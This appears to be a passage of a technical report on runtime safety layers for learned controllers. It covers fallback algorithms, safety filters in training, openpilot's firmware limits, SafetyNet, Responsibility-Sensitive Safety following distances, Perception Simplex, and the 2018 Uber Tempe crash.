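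In *Constrained Machine Learning Through Hyperspherical Representation* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025), the network predicts a direction from a fixed allowed point and a fraction of the distance to the edge of the allowed set, so it cannot produce a forbidden output. For example, if the allowed set is a circle of radius 10 and the fixed point is its centre, a fraction of 0.5 gives a point 5 units from the centre. On hourly time series, this method had a relative error of 0.130, against 0.124 for projection, and both satisfied every constraint. A network trained with penalties satisfied them in 98% of cases. In a separate test with 768 output values, converting the direction and fraction into an output took about one 700th as long as projection.

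In *SMLE*, Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) clip the values entering the network's last layer. That layer is simple enough for a solver to search for clipped values that would break the rule. If the search finds none, the network satisfies the rule for every input covered by the proof, and its outputs need no correction when it runs. It was slightly less accurate than networks whose outputs were corrected afterwards.

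These methods are fast, but they build the rules into the network. Changing a limit may therefore require new training or a new proof, whereas an ordinary rule layer needs only one new number.

### The guarantee behind asking again and falling back

Bansal and colleagues' Synergistic Simplex, the obstacle-detection design described earlier, combines a second request with a fallback. Bansal and colleagues set out the following algorithm:

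1. Check y. If it passes, execute it.
2. If it fails, translate the broken rules into a form that the model accepts and request a new proposal, ŷ.
3. Check ŷ. If it passes, execute it.
4. If it fails, execute the fallback f(s).

The second request can avoid unnecessary stops. In the team's earlier design, the car could respond to an obstacle that the model had missed only by stopping completely. Asking again takes time, but the algorithm does so only once, so a model that keeps failing cannot delay the fallback indefinitely.

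The theorem that the executed output is always in C(s) depends on the three assumptions described earlier: the check is sound (it never passes a forbidden output), a safe action always exists, and the software stays within its stated domain. More precisely, the second assumption is that the system starts in a set of states S such that, for every state s in S, the fallback f(s) is in C(s) and executing it keeps the system in S.

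The theorem holds for any model. If the model produced random numbers, the system would use its fallback most of the time, but every executed output would still be allowed.

The safe-action assumption covers what happens after a fallback, but not after a proposal that passes the check. For the guarantee to hold from one step to the next, the rules must also reject outputs that lead outside S, as the stopping rule v² ≤ 2bd does. Krasowski and colleagues include this requirement by counting an action as safe only if every state it could lead to also has a safe action available.

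### What fails when an assumption is false

If the check is not sound, the system can execute a forbidden output. For example, if a patient takes simvastatin but the record omits it, the check passes clarithromycin, which is forbidden in combination with simvastatin. Soundness requires only that the check block every forbidden output, so a check that rejects everything is sound, even though it also blocks many permitted outputs.

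If no safe action exists, the allowed set is empty. In the earlier stopping example, the car is 25 metres from a wall and could stop in time from 20 metres per second. At 22 metres per second, every command leads to a collision, so projection has no solution, masking removes every option and no candidate passes. The layer must still issue a command, and full braking would reduce the impact speed to about 9 metres per second. A ranking of bad outcomes, such as a rulebook, would put full braking first.

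An oversight can also produce rules that no output satisfies. For example, a fund that must invest all its money in nine stocks, with a cap of 10% on each, can invest at most 90%. Even when an allowed output exists, the software may not find it. Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable. They recommend reusing an earlier solution or switching to a fallback.

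A guarantee's stated domain can be narrower than it sounds. The safety layer in Bansal and colleagues' design uses a laser-based detector that is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, an obstacle 50 metres away must be at least 0.7 metres tall for the theorem to apply. The detector might still find a 0.5-metre box at that distance, but this is not guaranteed.

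### Comparing masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues compared three of these responses, masking, projection and replacement, by training models to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated drone. In replacement, the layer executes a safe action instead, without trying to stay close to the proposal. In this study, that action was usually a random safe one. The researchers trained each version with several learning algorithms and ten random starting points per algorithm.

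All three methods prevented every safety violation, whereas models without a layer were still breaking limits at the end of training. On the drone task, replacement had the highest average reward and changed fewer actions than projection, although projection makes the smallest change each time. This is because random replacement lets the model try the whole allowed set during training, while projection repeatedly moves its actions to the edge of that set.

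Adding a penalty whenever the layer intervened gave the best results for both replacement and projection. Reward rose above the average for models with no layer, and the layer intervened less often. Without the penalty, projection did much worse than replacement.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement partly because it is the easiest of the three methods to build for continuous outputs. However, the evidence for this ranking comes from only two simple balancing tasks, and masking could use only box-shaped sets. Replacement with a random safe action is also poorly suited to medicine, where nobody would replace a forbidden drug with a random permitted one.

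### Training a model behind a rule layer

The penalty result raises the question of how a layer affects what a model learns. Researchers who study this call the layer a safety filter. Many of these filters calculate or learn the allowed set instead of using rules written by hand.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best long-run performance behind an ideal filter equals the best that any safe model could achieve. An ideal filter blocks every action that would take the system outside the largest possible safe set, and changes nothing else. A model that always acts safely performs identically behind such a filter, because all its actions pass. Any other model behind the filter can't outperform the best safe model, because the system executes only safe actions, whatever the model proposes.

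The proof also assumes that training starts in a safe state and that neither the environment nor the filter changes. Oh and colleagues used approximations because exact methods for calculating the largest safe set do not scale beyond about six continuous variables, and their simulated car had more than 40. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and passed the action only if the car could still reach a safe stop. It allowed no violations in two tasks with five training runs each. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter.

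Models trained with either filter ended up performing as well as or better than those trained without one. In a task that rewarded driving fast around a circle inside four walls, the model with the simulation-based filter learned faster and scored significantly higher, probably because it spent less time crashing.

A filter that is too strict can reduce performance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a simulated cart-balancing task, removing one term from the filter's training left the filter valid but more restrictive, and the model controlled the cart less well.

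Even a good filter can deprive the model of useful information during training. Suppose a filter reduces any speed above 30 to 30. Proposals of 40 and 90 then produce the same speed and earn the same reward, so training does not favor 40 over 90. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing and compare its effects in two arrangements. If developers treat the filter as part of the environment, the model learns about the filter indirectly, from the results of its actions. If they build the filter into the model, the training algorithm calculates how small changes in the proposal affect the executed output. When the filter cancels out a change, the calculated effect is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

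Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the model. With a suitable remedy, such as a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, building the filter into the model could match or outperform keeping it outside. The penalty is larger for a proposal of 90 than for one of 40, so training favours proposals closer to the limit.

Without such a penalty, a model may come to depend on the filter, because a proposal of 90 works as long as the filter reduces it to 30. In *FAITH* (2026), for example, the reward contains no safety term, and the model adapts to the filter only through the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot controllers that learn to work with their filter and avoid unnecessary overrides. It treats it as critical that training and deployment use the same filter. Oh and colleagues' theorem likewise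 applies to the model and filter together, not to the model alone.

Some models need less correction as they train. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a planner for a drifting car. Early in training, the filter made large changes to the planner's proposals, and the car still strayed so far from its path that runs ended early. Later, the planner proposed smoother paths and the filter intervened less. But a low intervention rate in training does not show that a model is safe without its filter, since one rare unsafe proposal could cause a crash.

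Adding a filter only after training can also make a system oscillate between the controller's actions and the filter's. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this happened because the controller did not account for its filter and kept proposing unsafe actions, which the filter overrode each time.

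## Driving: limits on acceleration, braking and steering

Braking and turning share the grip of a car's tyres. If a is the car's acceleration or braking along the road and s is its sideways acceleration in a bend, the two must satisfy

√(a² + s²) ≤ μg

where μg is about 7.8 metres per second squared on a dry road, as calculated earlier. The sideways acceleration in a bend of radius R is v²/R. A car that takes an 80-metre bend at 20 metres per second therefore has a sideways acceleration of 5, which leaves √(7.8² − 5²), or about 6, for braking. A command to brake at 7 would pass a check on braking alone, but the tyres couldn't deliver it in this bend.

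Most driver-assistance systems stay far below the friction limit. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the standard numbered ISO 15622, covers adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set gap behind the vehicle in front. Its stated purpose is to relieve the driver, and the driver remains in charge. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives the standard's bounds on acceleration and braking. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), which treats cruise control as a comfort function, gives a limit on how quickly braking may build up:

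| Quantity | Low speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration (metres per second squared) | 4 | 2 |
| Maximum braking (metres per second squared) | 5 | 3.5 |
| Maximum build-up of braking (metres per second cubed) | 5 | 2.5 |

At high speed, cruise control is therefore allowed less than half the braking possible on a dry road. Gentle limits are more comfortable and give the driver time to notice and correct a mistake. If the system brakes for a shadow for one second, the car slows by 3.5 metres per second under this cap. Full braking would slow it by 8 and give the driver behind less time to react.

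The caps can also cause problems in ordinary traffic. *Robustness analysis of car-following models* warns that they can make car-following unstable or even cause collisions. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) proves that a well-designed controller damps changes of speed as they pass back along a line of cars, but the proof assumes unlimited acceleration and braking.

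### openpilot and its safety firmware

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It runs on a device that owners connect to their cars, where it replaces the factory lane-keeping and, on some models, the adaptive cruise control. A neural network works out where the car should go. For *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, comma.ai trained this network entirely in a simulator that was itself a neural network.

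A separate microcontroller, the panda, connects the device to the car's internal network. Its firmware, which comes from comma.ai's *opendbc* project, checks each control message before the car receives it. This firmware is an output rule layer, and comma.ai's *Safety* page gives the two requirements behind it:

- The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button.
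- The car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

The firmware enforces the first requirement with a yes-or-no variable. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, turning on cruise control sets the variable to "allowed", and pressing the brake always cancels that setting. While the variable is off, the firmware blocks openpilot's control messages, whatever the network outputs.

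For the second requirement, comma.ai follows ISO 15622 and ISO 11270, the standard for lane-keeping systems. According to comma.ai, the sideways limits mean that maximum actuation takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 metre off its path. If the sideways acceleration were constant, it would be 2 × 1/0.9², or about 2.5 metres per second squared.

That leaves a driver little time to react. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, a guide to settings for a driving-safety model, puts a common-sense human response time at about 2 seconds. At the same acceleration, the car would move 5 metres sideways in that time, more than the width of a lane. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel the pull and resist it sooner.

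The limits for speed control are simpler. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), which reproduced the firmware's logic in a simulator, gives them as 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking. These match the high-speed bounds in the table above. The main software can set stricter limits. For example, openpilot's code for Toyotas has capped acceleration at 1.5 m/s² to make the car easier to tune.

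### What happens to an excessive command

Suppose openpilot's planning software calculates an acceleration of 4. Normally the main software clips the number to its own limits before sending any message. If a bug lets the 4 through, the firmware drops the message because 4 exceeds the maximum of 2.

The firmware rejects the command instead of clipping it to 2. In the simulated version, only commands that pass the checks go on to the car, and comma.ai's *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common* likewise tests whether the firmware sends or refuses each message. Rejection is more cautious because an out-of-range message suggests that the main software is faulty, and clipping would still let a faulty program accelerate the car as hard as the rules permit.

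Steering also needs a check on the rate of change. The firmware's limits for Fords apply to curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn in metres. One version caps curvature at 0.02, which corresponds to a turn with a radius of 50 metres. At 25 metres per second, it also lets curvature increase by at most 0.0001 from one message to the next.

Imagine a Ford at that speed in a gentle bend with a curvature of 0.001. A faulty program sends a command for 0.005, a turn of radius 200 metres:

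1. Range check: 0.005 is below 0.02, so the command passes.
2. Rate check: the change is 0.004, or 40 times the permitted step, so the firmware rejects the message.

The fixed range check is weak at motorway speeds. At 25 metres per second, a curvature of 0.02 means a sideways acceleration of 25² × 0.02 = 12.5 metres per second squared, well beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. A long series of small steps could approach that curvature without breaking the rate rule. However, a further check keeps the command within 0.002 of the car's measured curvature, and the car's own steering system also has limits.

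comma.ai redesigned the steering check when it added Teslas in *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025). The new version uses the same maximum sideways acceleration and the same maximum rate of change of that acceleration at every speed, and comma.ai planned to extend it to Fords, Nissans and some Toyotas. For a maximum sideways acceleration of A, the greatest permitted curvature is

A/v²

The limit now becomes stricter as speed increases, as the physics requires. If A is 3, for example, the tightest permitted turn has a radius of 33 metres at 10 metres per second and 300 metres at 30 metres per second.

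A rate limit also makes an isolated error nearly harmless. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) calculates that, under openpilot's limits at the time, one bad camera frame could move a car travelling at 45 miles per hour only about 0.3 millimetres sideways, even with a steering command of 90 degrees. Many bad frames in a row can still add up to a large turn, because each small step passes the check.

When the firmware rejects a message, it sends nothing in its place. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* argues that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a Level 2 system, where a driver supervises the automated steering and speed control, but this is true only if the driver takes over in time. If the steering returned to straight ahead in a bend of radius 500 metres, a car travelling at 25 metres per second would be 2.5 metres off course after 2 seconds. One rejected message won't cause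 this, since the next may pass, but a persistent fault could.

### Why the check is easy to verify

The firmware only has to track the previous command, a few measurements such as speed and steering, and whether the driver has engaged the system or touched the pedals. It doesn't need to recognise a pedestrian or predict what another car will do. Its checks are a few comparisons, which take a microcontroller almost no time.

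Such checks are also unusually easy to test. If the limit is 2, testing values just below, at and just above 2 will catch most mistakes in the comparison. A message can hold only a finite number of values, so a tester could try them all, but comma.ai found that testing around the boundaries was enough and cut its test time by 31%. The tests must run every line of the safety code for each supported type of car.

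comma.ai also tests the tests. A program makes small deliberate errors in the safety code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and checks that at least one test fails each time. A new version of this program, introduced with *openpilot 0.11*, takes 30 seconds, while the old one took 45 minutes. Developers can therefore run it after every change. This is good evidence that the code enforces its limits, though it can't establish that 3.5 is the right limit for braking.

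Retraining the network doesn't require changing these checks. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), comma.ai removed hand-written planning software from its steering and from an experimental speed-control mode, and it changed how it trained the network in the next major release.

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. That is fair for the limits on control messages, but the safety case also relies on an attentive driver, whom openpilot monitors with a camera and another neural network. comma.ai's *Limitations* page says this monitor cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver.

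The firmware protects only the cars that run it. Because openpilot is open source, anyone can publish a modified version, called a fork. comma.ai requires forks to keep the driver monitoring and the checks on excessive actuation, and any fork that changes the safety code must pass the full set of safety tests. comma.ai bans violators and their users from its servers, but the ban doesn't stop their cars from driving. Researchers can also leave out the firmware's checks by accident. The panda's checks are inactive when openpilot runs in the driving simulator CARLA, so the 2023 study added a virtual panda.

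### Harm within the limits

A limit on braking can forbid the action that would prevent a crash. By the earlier stopping rule, v² ≤ 2bd, a car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the results are:

| Braking (metres per second squared) | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 57 metres | 13.8 metres per second |
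| 5 | 40 metres | 10 metres per second |
| 8 | 25 metres | Stops 5 metres short |

The car needs to brake at 6.7 metres per second squared or more to avoid the obstacle. This is possible on a dry road but exceeds the cruise-control cap of 3.5, so under the cap the car hits the obstacle at about 50 kilometres per hour. The actual impact speed would be higher because braking takes time to build up. If deceleration increased at 2.5 metres per second cubed, the car would take 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, and its stopping distance would grow from 57 to about 71 metres.

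The opposite mistake, a missed harm, is just as serious. Suppose the network misses a stopped car and the software sends a command to accelerate at 0.5. The command passes every check because it is between −3.5 and 2, the change from the previous command is small, and the driver hasn't touched the brake. The firmware doesn't track the distance to the car ahead, so it treats the command the same way it would on an empty road.

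Tighter limits would not help. Even a cap of 0.1 on acceleration would let the car roll into the obstacle, and a tighter cap on braking would make the crash worse. The layer would need to apply the stopping rule, which requires a reliable measurement of the distance to the obstacle.

In openpilot, that measurement depends largely on the learned model. *openpilot 0.10* reports that detection of stopped cars improved after comma.ai reduced the share of low-speed frames ignored in training for this task from 78% to 52%. The *Limitations* page still says that the cruise control may not work properly when there are stationary vehicles or in any situation that requires abrupt braking. On curves, the cruise control may accelerate to the set speed because it fails to detect a vehicle in the same lane.

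ISO 15622 permits much of this. It does not require cruise control to respond to stationary or slow objects, and it defines slow as less than 1 metre per second or 10% of the car's own speed, whichever is greater. If the system ignores stationary objects, the manufacturer must say so in the owner's manual.

The driver is supposed to compensate for these limits. But at 20 metres per second, a driver who takes 2 seconds to respond travels 40 metres before braking and needs another 25 to stop, so they must notice the problem at least 65 metres away. Noticing it at 30 metres is too late, so the driver has to watch the road continuously and not wait for the system to fail.

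The other protection is automatic emergency braking, a separate system that acts when a collision is imminent, so it can brake harder than would be tolerable in everyday cruise control. In the 30-metre example, it could stop the car in time if it reached a braking level of 8 within a quarter of a second, since the car travels another 5 metres with each further quarter-second of delay.

openpilot relies on the car manufacturer for this. comma.ai's *What is openpilot?* states that the software preserves the car's safety features other than the lane-keeping and cruise functions it replaces, and the Tesla version keeps the factory emergency braking. The *opendbc* project lists emergency braking of its own only as a long-term goal. Owners still need to check their particular model. On some Hyundais, for example, the firmware allows a message that keeps one of the car's own control units disabled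 while openpilot controls the speed, and any other function that depends on that unit may stop working as well.

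## Driving: checks on the planned path and the choice of fallback

openpilot's firmware checks one command at a time, so it passes a gentle acceleration towards a stopped car. A rule layer can catch that mistake if it checks the planned path, meaning where the car will be over the next few seconds. Such a layer needs to know where other road users are and where they are likely to go. If the car has no driver, it also needs a fallback that is safe without one.

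### SafetyNet

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put a layer of this kind behind a neural network that drove a car through central San Francisco. The network had learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving. Its proposed output is a trajectory, a list of the car's future positions, speeds, accelerations and curvatures at equal intervals of time. The layer rejects the trajectory if it fails any of these checks:

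1. Physical limits: acceleration, sideways acceleration, curvature and their rates of change must stay within bounds that the team found by testing the vehicle. In practice the team usually set tighter bounds, for comfort.
2. Traffic law: the car must not run a red light or a stop sign, take another vehicle's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
3. Collisions: the car must not overlap with the predicted position of any other road user, and must keep a minimum distance and time gap.

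When the layer rejects the network's proposal, it generates a set of simple trajectories that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some hold a distance to the vehicle ahead and some make an emergency stop. The layer runs the same checks on all of them and executes the one closest to the proposal.

Suppose the network's path would clip the corner of a bus. Holding the current speed in the lane would also lead to a collision, so the layer discards it. Dropping back behind the bus and stopping immediately both pass the checks, and the car drops back because that is closer to the path the network proposed.

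The team compared the network with and without the layer in simulation, using 80 hours of recorded driving that the network had not seen:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With the layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision here means coming within 5 centimetres of a vehicle, an obstacle or the edge of the road. Passive driving means the simulated car was behind the human driver in the recording and more than 5 metres per second slower. The increase results from the layer's caution, and Vitelli and colleagues call it a necessary trade-off.

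Harsh braking fell almost as much as collisions did, probably because the lane-following candidates are smoother than the paths they replace. With the layer, collisions stayed close to zero even when the network had learned from less than 50 hours of driving, whereas adding training data without the layer reduced collisions only slowly.

Even so, 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is one every 217 miles, which is far too many for a car without a safety driver. The simulation also made collisions less likely by letting the other vehicles slow down to avoid them.

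In a test of a little over 150 miles on the streets of San Francisco, with safety drivers on board, the layer's fallback trajectories controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time. That figure includes false blocks, and the team did not report how many interventions were necessary. At the collision rates seen in simulation, the network alone would have had about 14 collisions over that distance and the full system 0.7, so even a collision-free run would have been weak evidence of the full system's safety.

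Vitelli and colleagues also looked at why the layer intervened. The network took corners too tightly and treated large vehicles as if they were ordinary size. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. The team traced this failure to artificial disturbances added during training.

### The collision risk that SafetyNet missed

In one simulated case, the network's trajectory took the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic. The layer accepted the trajectory because no rule limited how close the car could come to a lane boundary and the prediction showed the oncoming vehicle staying clear. When that vehicle suddenly changed speed, the layer switched to a fallback trajectory, but it was too late to keep a comfortable distance between the two vehicles.

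The team gives two causes. The first is the missing rule about lane boundaries, which an engineer could add quickly. The second is that the layer did not fully allow for uncertainty in its predictions. This is harder to fix because a layer that assumed any oncoming driver might do anything would reject nearly every path on a two-way street.

Another weakness, which the experiments did not test, is that the checks and the network both use the positions that the car's perception system reports. If perception misses a pedestrian, the network plans a path through them and the layer does not reject it, which would be a common-cause failure.

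### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

One way to handle uncertainty about other drivers is to fix in advance how badly they may behave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, did this at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems then owned by Intel. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, formalise five principles:

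- do not hit anyone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- right of way is given, not taken;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- if you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Their argument for rules was partly statistical. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, so showing that a car is as safe as a human driver would take about 30 million miles of driving. Showing that it is a thousand times safer would take 30 billion miles. Engineers would also have to repeat the driving after every change to the planning software, which they would not have to do with a proof about the rules.

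The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes the following sequence. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. Then it brakes, perhaps less hard than the front car. The distance is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

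Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it applies afterward, and B is the maximum braking the front car is assumed to apply.

Take both cars at 20 metres per second, with illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared:

- while responding, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 metres per second;
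- it then needs 21.5²/(2 × 6) = 38.5 metres to stop;
- the front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The minimum distance is 10.4 + 38.5 − 25 = 23.9 metres. The "two-second rule" taught to human drivers, which Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page offers as a comparison, would give 40 metres at this speed.

The answer depends heavily on B, which the rear car cannot measure:

| Assumed braking of the front car, B (metres per second squared) | Minimum distance (metres) |
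|---|---|
| 6 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 28.9 |
| 12 | 32.2 |
| No limit | 48.9 |

In the last row, the rear car treats the front car as if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. But a lower value for the front car's braking can turn out to be too low. If the rear car assumes 8 metres per second squared and follows at 23.9 metres, and the front car brakes at 10, the rear car is 5 metres short of the distance it needs to stop and hits the front car at about 7.7 metres per second, or 28 kilometres per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may expect of one another.

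When the distance falls below d, the car must make a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The car starts to drive only when the distance is safe. Before a collision can happen, the distance must become unsafe, and from that moment the proper response guarantees that the car either restores a safe distance or stops without hitting anything. Either outcome returns the car to the proof's starting condition, so the same reasoning applies again.

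The same method works when there are many other cars. The layer calculates the greatest acceleration that each of them allows and applies the lowest of these limits. This would fail if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, because the car might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The model avoids such conflicts by making the rear car responsible.

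Responsibility also affects the minimum distance between cars that meet head-on. Both must brake, but the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. If the car in its proper lane brakes at 3 and the other at 6, the minimum distance is 136 metres with the speeds and response values above.

### Criticisms of RSS and the replies

A car can obey RSS and still crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy motorway. It can't prevent one of them from swerving into it, and it could avoid the situation only by staying in the car park. They promise only that a compliant car will not cause an accident. There would be no accidents only if every road user followed the rules. Mobileye's follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), repeats this condition when it adapts the model to assist human drivers.

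Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the distance formula compares only where the two vehicles come to rest, so it can give too short a distance. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared follows a lorry that can manage only 4, both travelling at 20 metres per second. The car would stop in 39 metres and the lorry in 50, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the lorry is already slowing down while the car is responding, and a car right behind it would run into it. The correct minimum in this example is about 2.4 metres.

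Intel funded this study and employed one of its authors, so the correction came from inside the project. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, and the formula is correct under that assumption. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for cases where the front car does not brake harder. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* later identified the same gap and extended the model to cover it.

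An engineer had earlier used LinkedIn to report a smaller error in the original derivation, which Braun (2018) corrected in *Minimum safe distance*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. These episodes show that even a one-line rule needs checking by people who did not write it.

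The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the parameters' true values. The front car may have better tyres or upgraded brakes, and the rear car's brakes may be hot or wet. In snow, the front car's wheels may be on a cleared track while the rear car's are on ice a few centimetres to the side. If the rear car in the example above can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the minimum distance rises from 23.9 to about 217 metres. Koopman and colleagues calculate more than half a kilometre for a similar case at 25 metres per second.

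Such distances would be unacceptable on a dry summer road, so Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving the rule for the worst case in each. The car would switch between sets based on the available evidence, for instance when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would switch to a set that assumes a child is about to follow.

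This is a sensible way to avoid driving everywhere as if on ice, but the guarantee now depends on the car choosing the right set, and the proof doesn't cover how often it will choose wrongly. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the approach at least separates what engineers can prove from what they have to estimate.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS describes the motion of cars in equations but does not state its obligations and permissions in a formal logic, so nobody can derive what they imply together. The paper provides such a logic for the planning level.

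Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* applies the rules to 37 types of situation that precede crashes, which together account for about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles in US data from 2004. This theoretical analysis shows what the rules would require in each situation, but does not measure how many crashes they prevent. Even a correct formula does not help if the car misjudges the distance.

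### A separate check for obstacles

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, addressed wrong measurements. They reviewed four fatal crashes of automated cars with available official reports, and in all of them the software had missed or disregarded something in the car's path. Their safety layer therefore has its own obstacle detector, the laser-based one described earlier, which separates obstacles from the ground using geometry and no machine learning.

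The detector does not need to know what an obstacle is, because a car must avoid a lorry and a fallen tree alike. For each obstacle it finds, the layer takes the following steps:

1. If the main system has also detected the obstacle, do nothing.
2. If not, work out whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop.
3. If they could, brake.

The detector's range for the lowest obstacle that matters sets a speed limit. If D is the distance available for stopping and a the braking, the earlier stopping rule for a speed v, with a computing delay L added, becomes

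vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D

The team simulated braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, with a delay of 0.01 seconds and the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, as the obstacle. The speed limit was 17.71 metres per second, about 64 kilometres per hour, which gives a stopping distance of 21 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that first detected the obstacle 21 metres away would hit it at about 9 metres per second.

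The team ran 2,400 simulations with different starting speeds and distances. Below the limit, a car whose main system missed the obstacle did exactly as well as one that braked from the start. Above the limit, it crashed more often than the car that braked from the start.

The team also tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison marked 163 as possibly missed. The team inspected these 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found them all. In 153 cases the human-drawn box was larger than the object or misplaced, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two. The result is encouraging, but the test covered 16 scenes in clear weather, and the people who judged the doubtful cases had designed the system.

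The guarantee covers only failures to detect obstacles that are stationary or moving away. If a deer jumps into the road and the main system misses it, the layer brakes. Once the main system detects the deer, the layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and that the layer cannot judge which is worse.

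### False braking

A check that brakes for obstacles in the car's path will sometimes brake for obstacles outside it. Bansal and colleagues measured this in their work on Synergistic Simplex. They placed an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, where it was no danger, and made the main system miss it. With the main system alone, the car drove past in all ten runs. With the Perception Simplex layer added, it completed only one run in ten, because in the others it stopped for the obstacle.

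The team then also gave the layer the position of the lane markings. The car now eased off the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane, without braking. It completed seven of ten runs, and there were no collisions in any version. The remaining stops happened when the obstacle appeared to stick out slightly into the car's own lane.

The checker took lane markings from the main system's neural network, which safety engineers would normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues prove that this use is acceptable because lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection, and a failure of obstacle detection alone cannot cause a crash. If both fail together, the new design is riskier than the old one. They also prove that the checker must not use anything the obstacle detector relies on, since one fault could then cause errors in both.

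Another remedy is the second request described earlier, if it reaches the planner early enough for the car to change lanes. In a different simulator, with the obstacle directly ahead, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs without an emergency stop.

A checking layer runs so often that even a very accurate one can make the car brake needlessly. If it runs ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, the car will brake for no reason about once every three hours. Passengers dislike this, and the driver behind may not stop in time. A designer can prevent most of these events by making the layer wait until an alarm has lasted a full second, but a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres in that time.

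### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Uber's test cars had a delay of this kind. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the road was dry and had street lighting.

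The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the investigation. A rule that Uber called "action suppression" then blocked hard braking for one second. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that engineers had added the rule to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The human safety driver was the fallback during that second.

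In this report's terms, action suppression was a check on the planner's output, and it blocked the only output that could have helped. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for that second would have slowed the car from about 18 metres per second to about 11. The collision might still have happened, but it would have been much less violent.

The rule had no information about whether the driver was watching the road, and a video showed her looking down just before the crash. The rule also could not distinguish this alarm from a false one. The perception system had kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and Perception Simplex notes that these changes led the system to disregard her.

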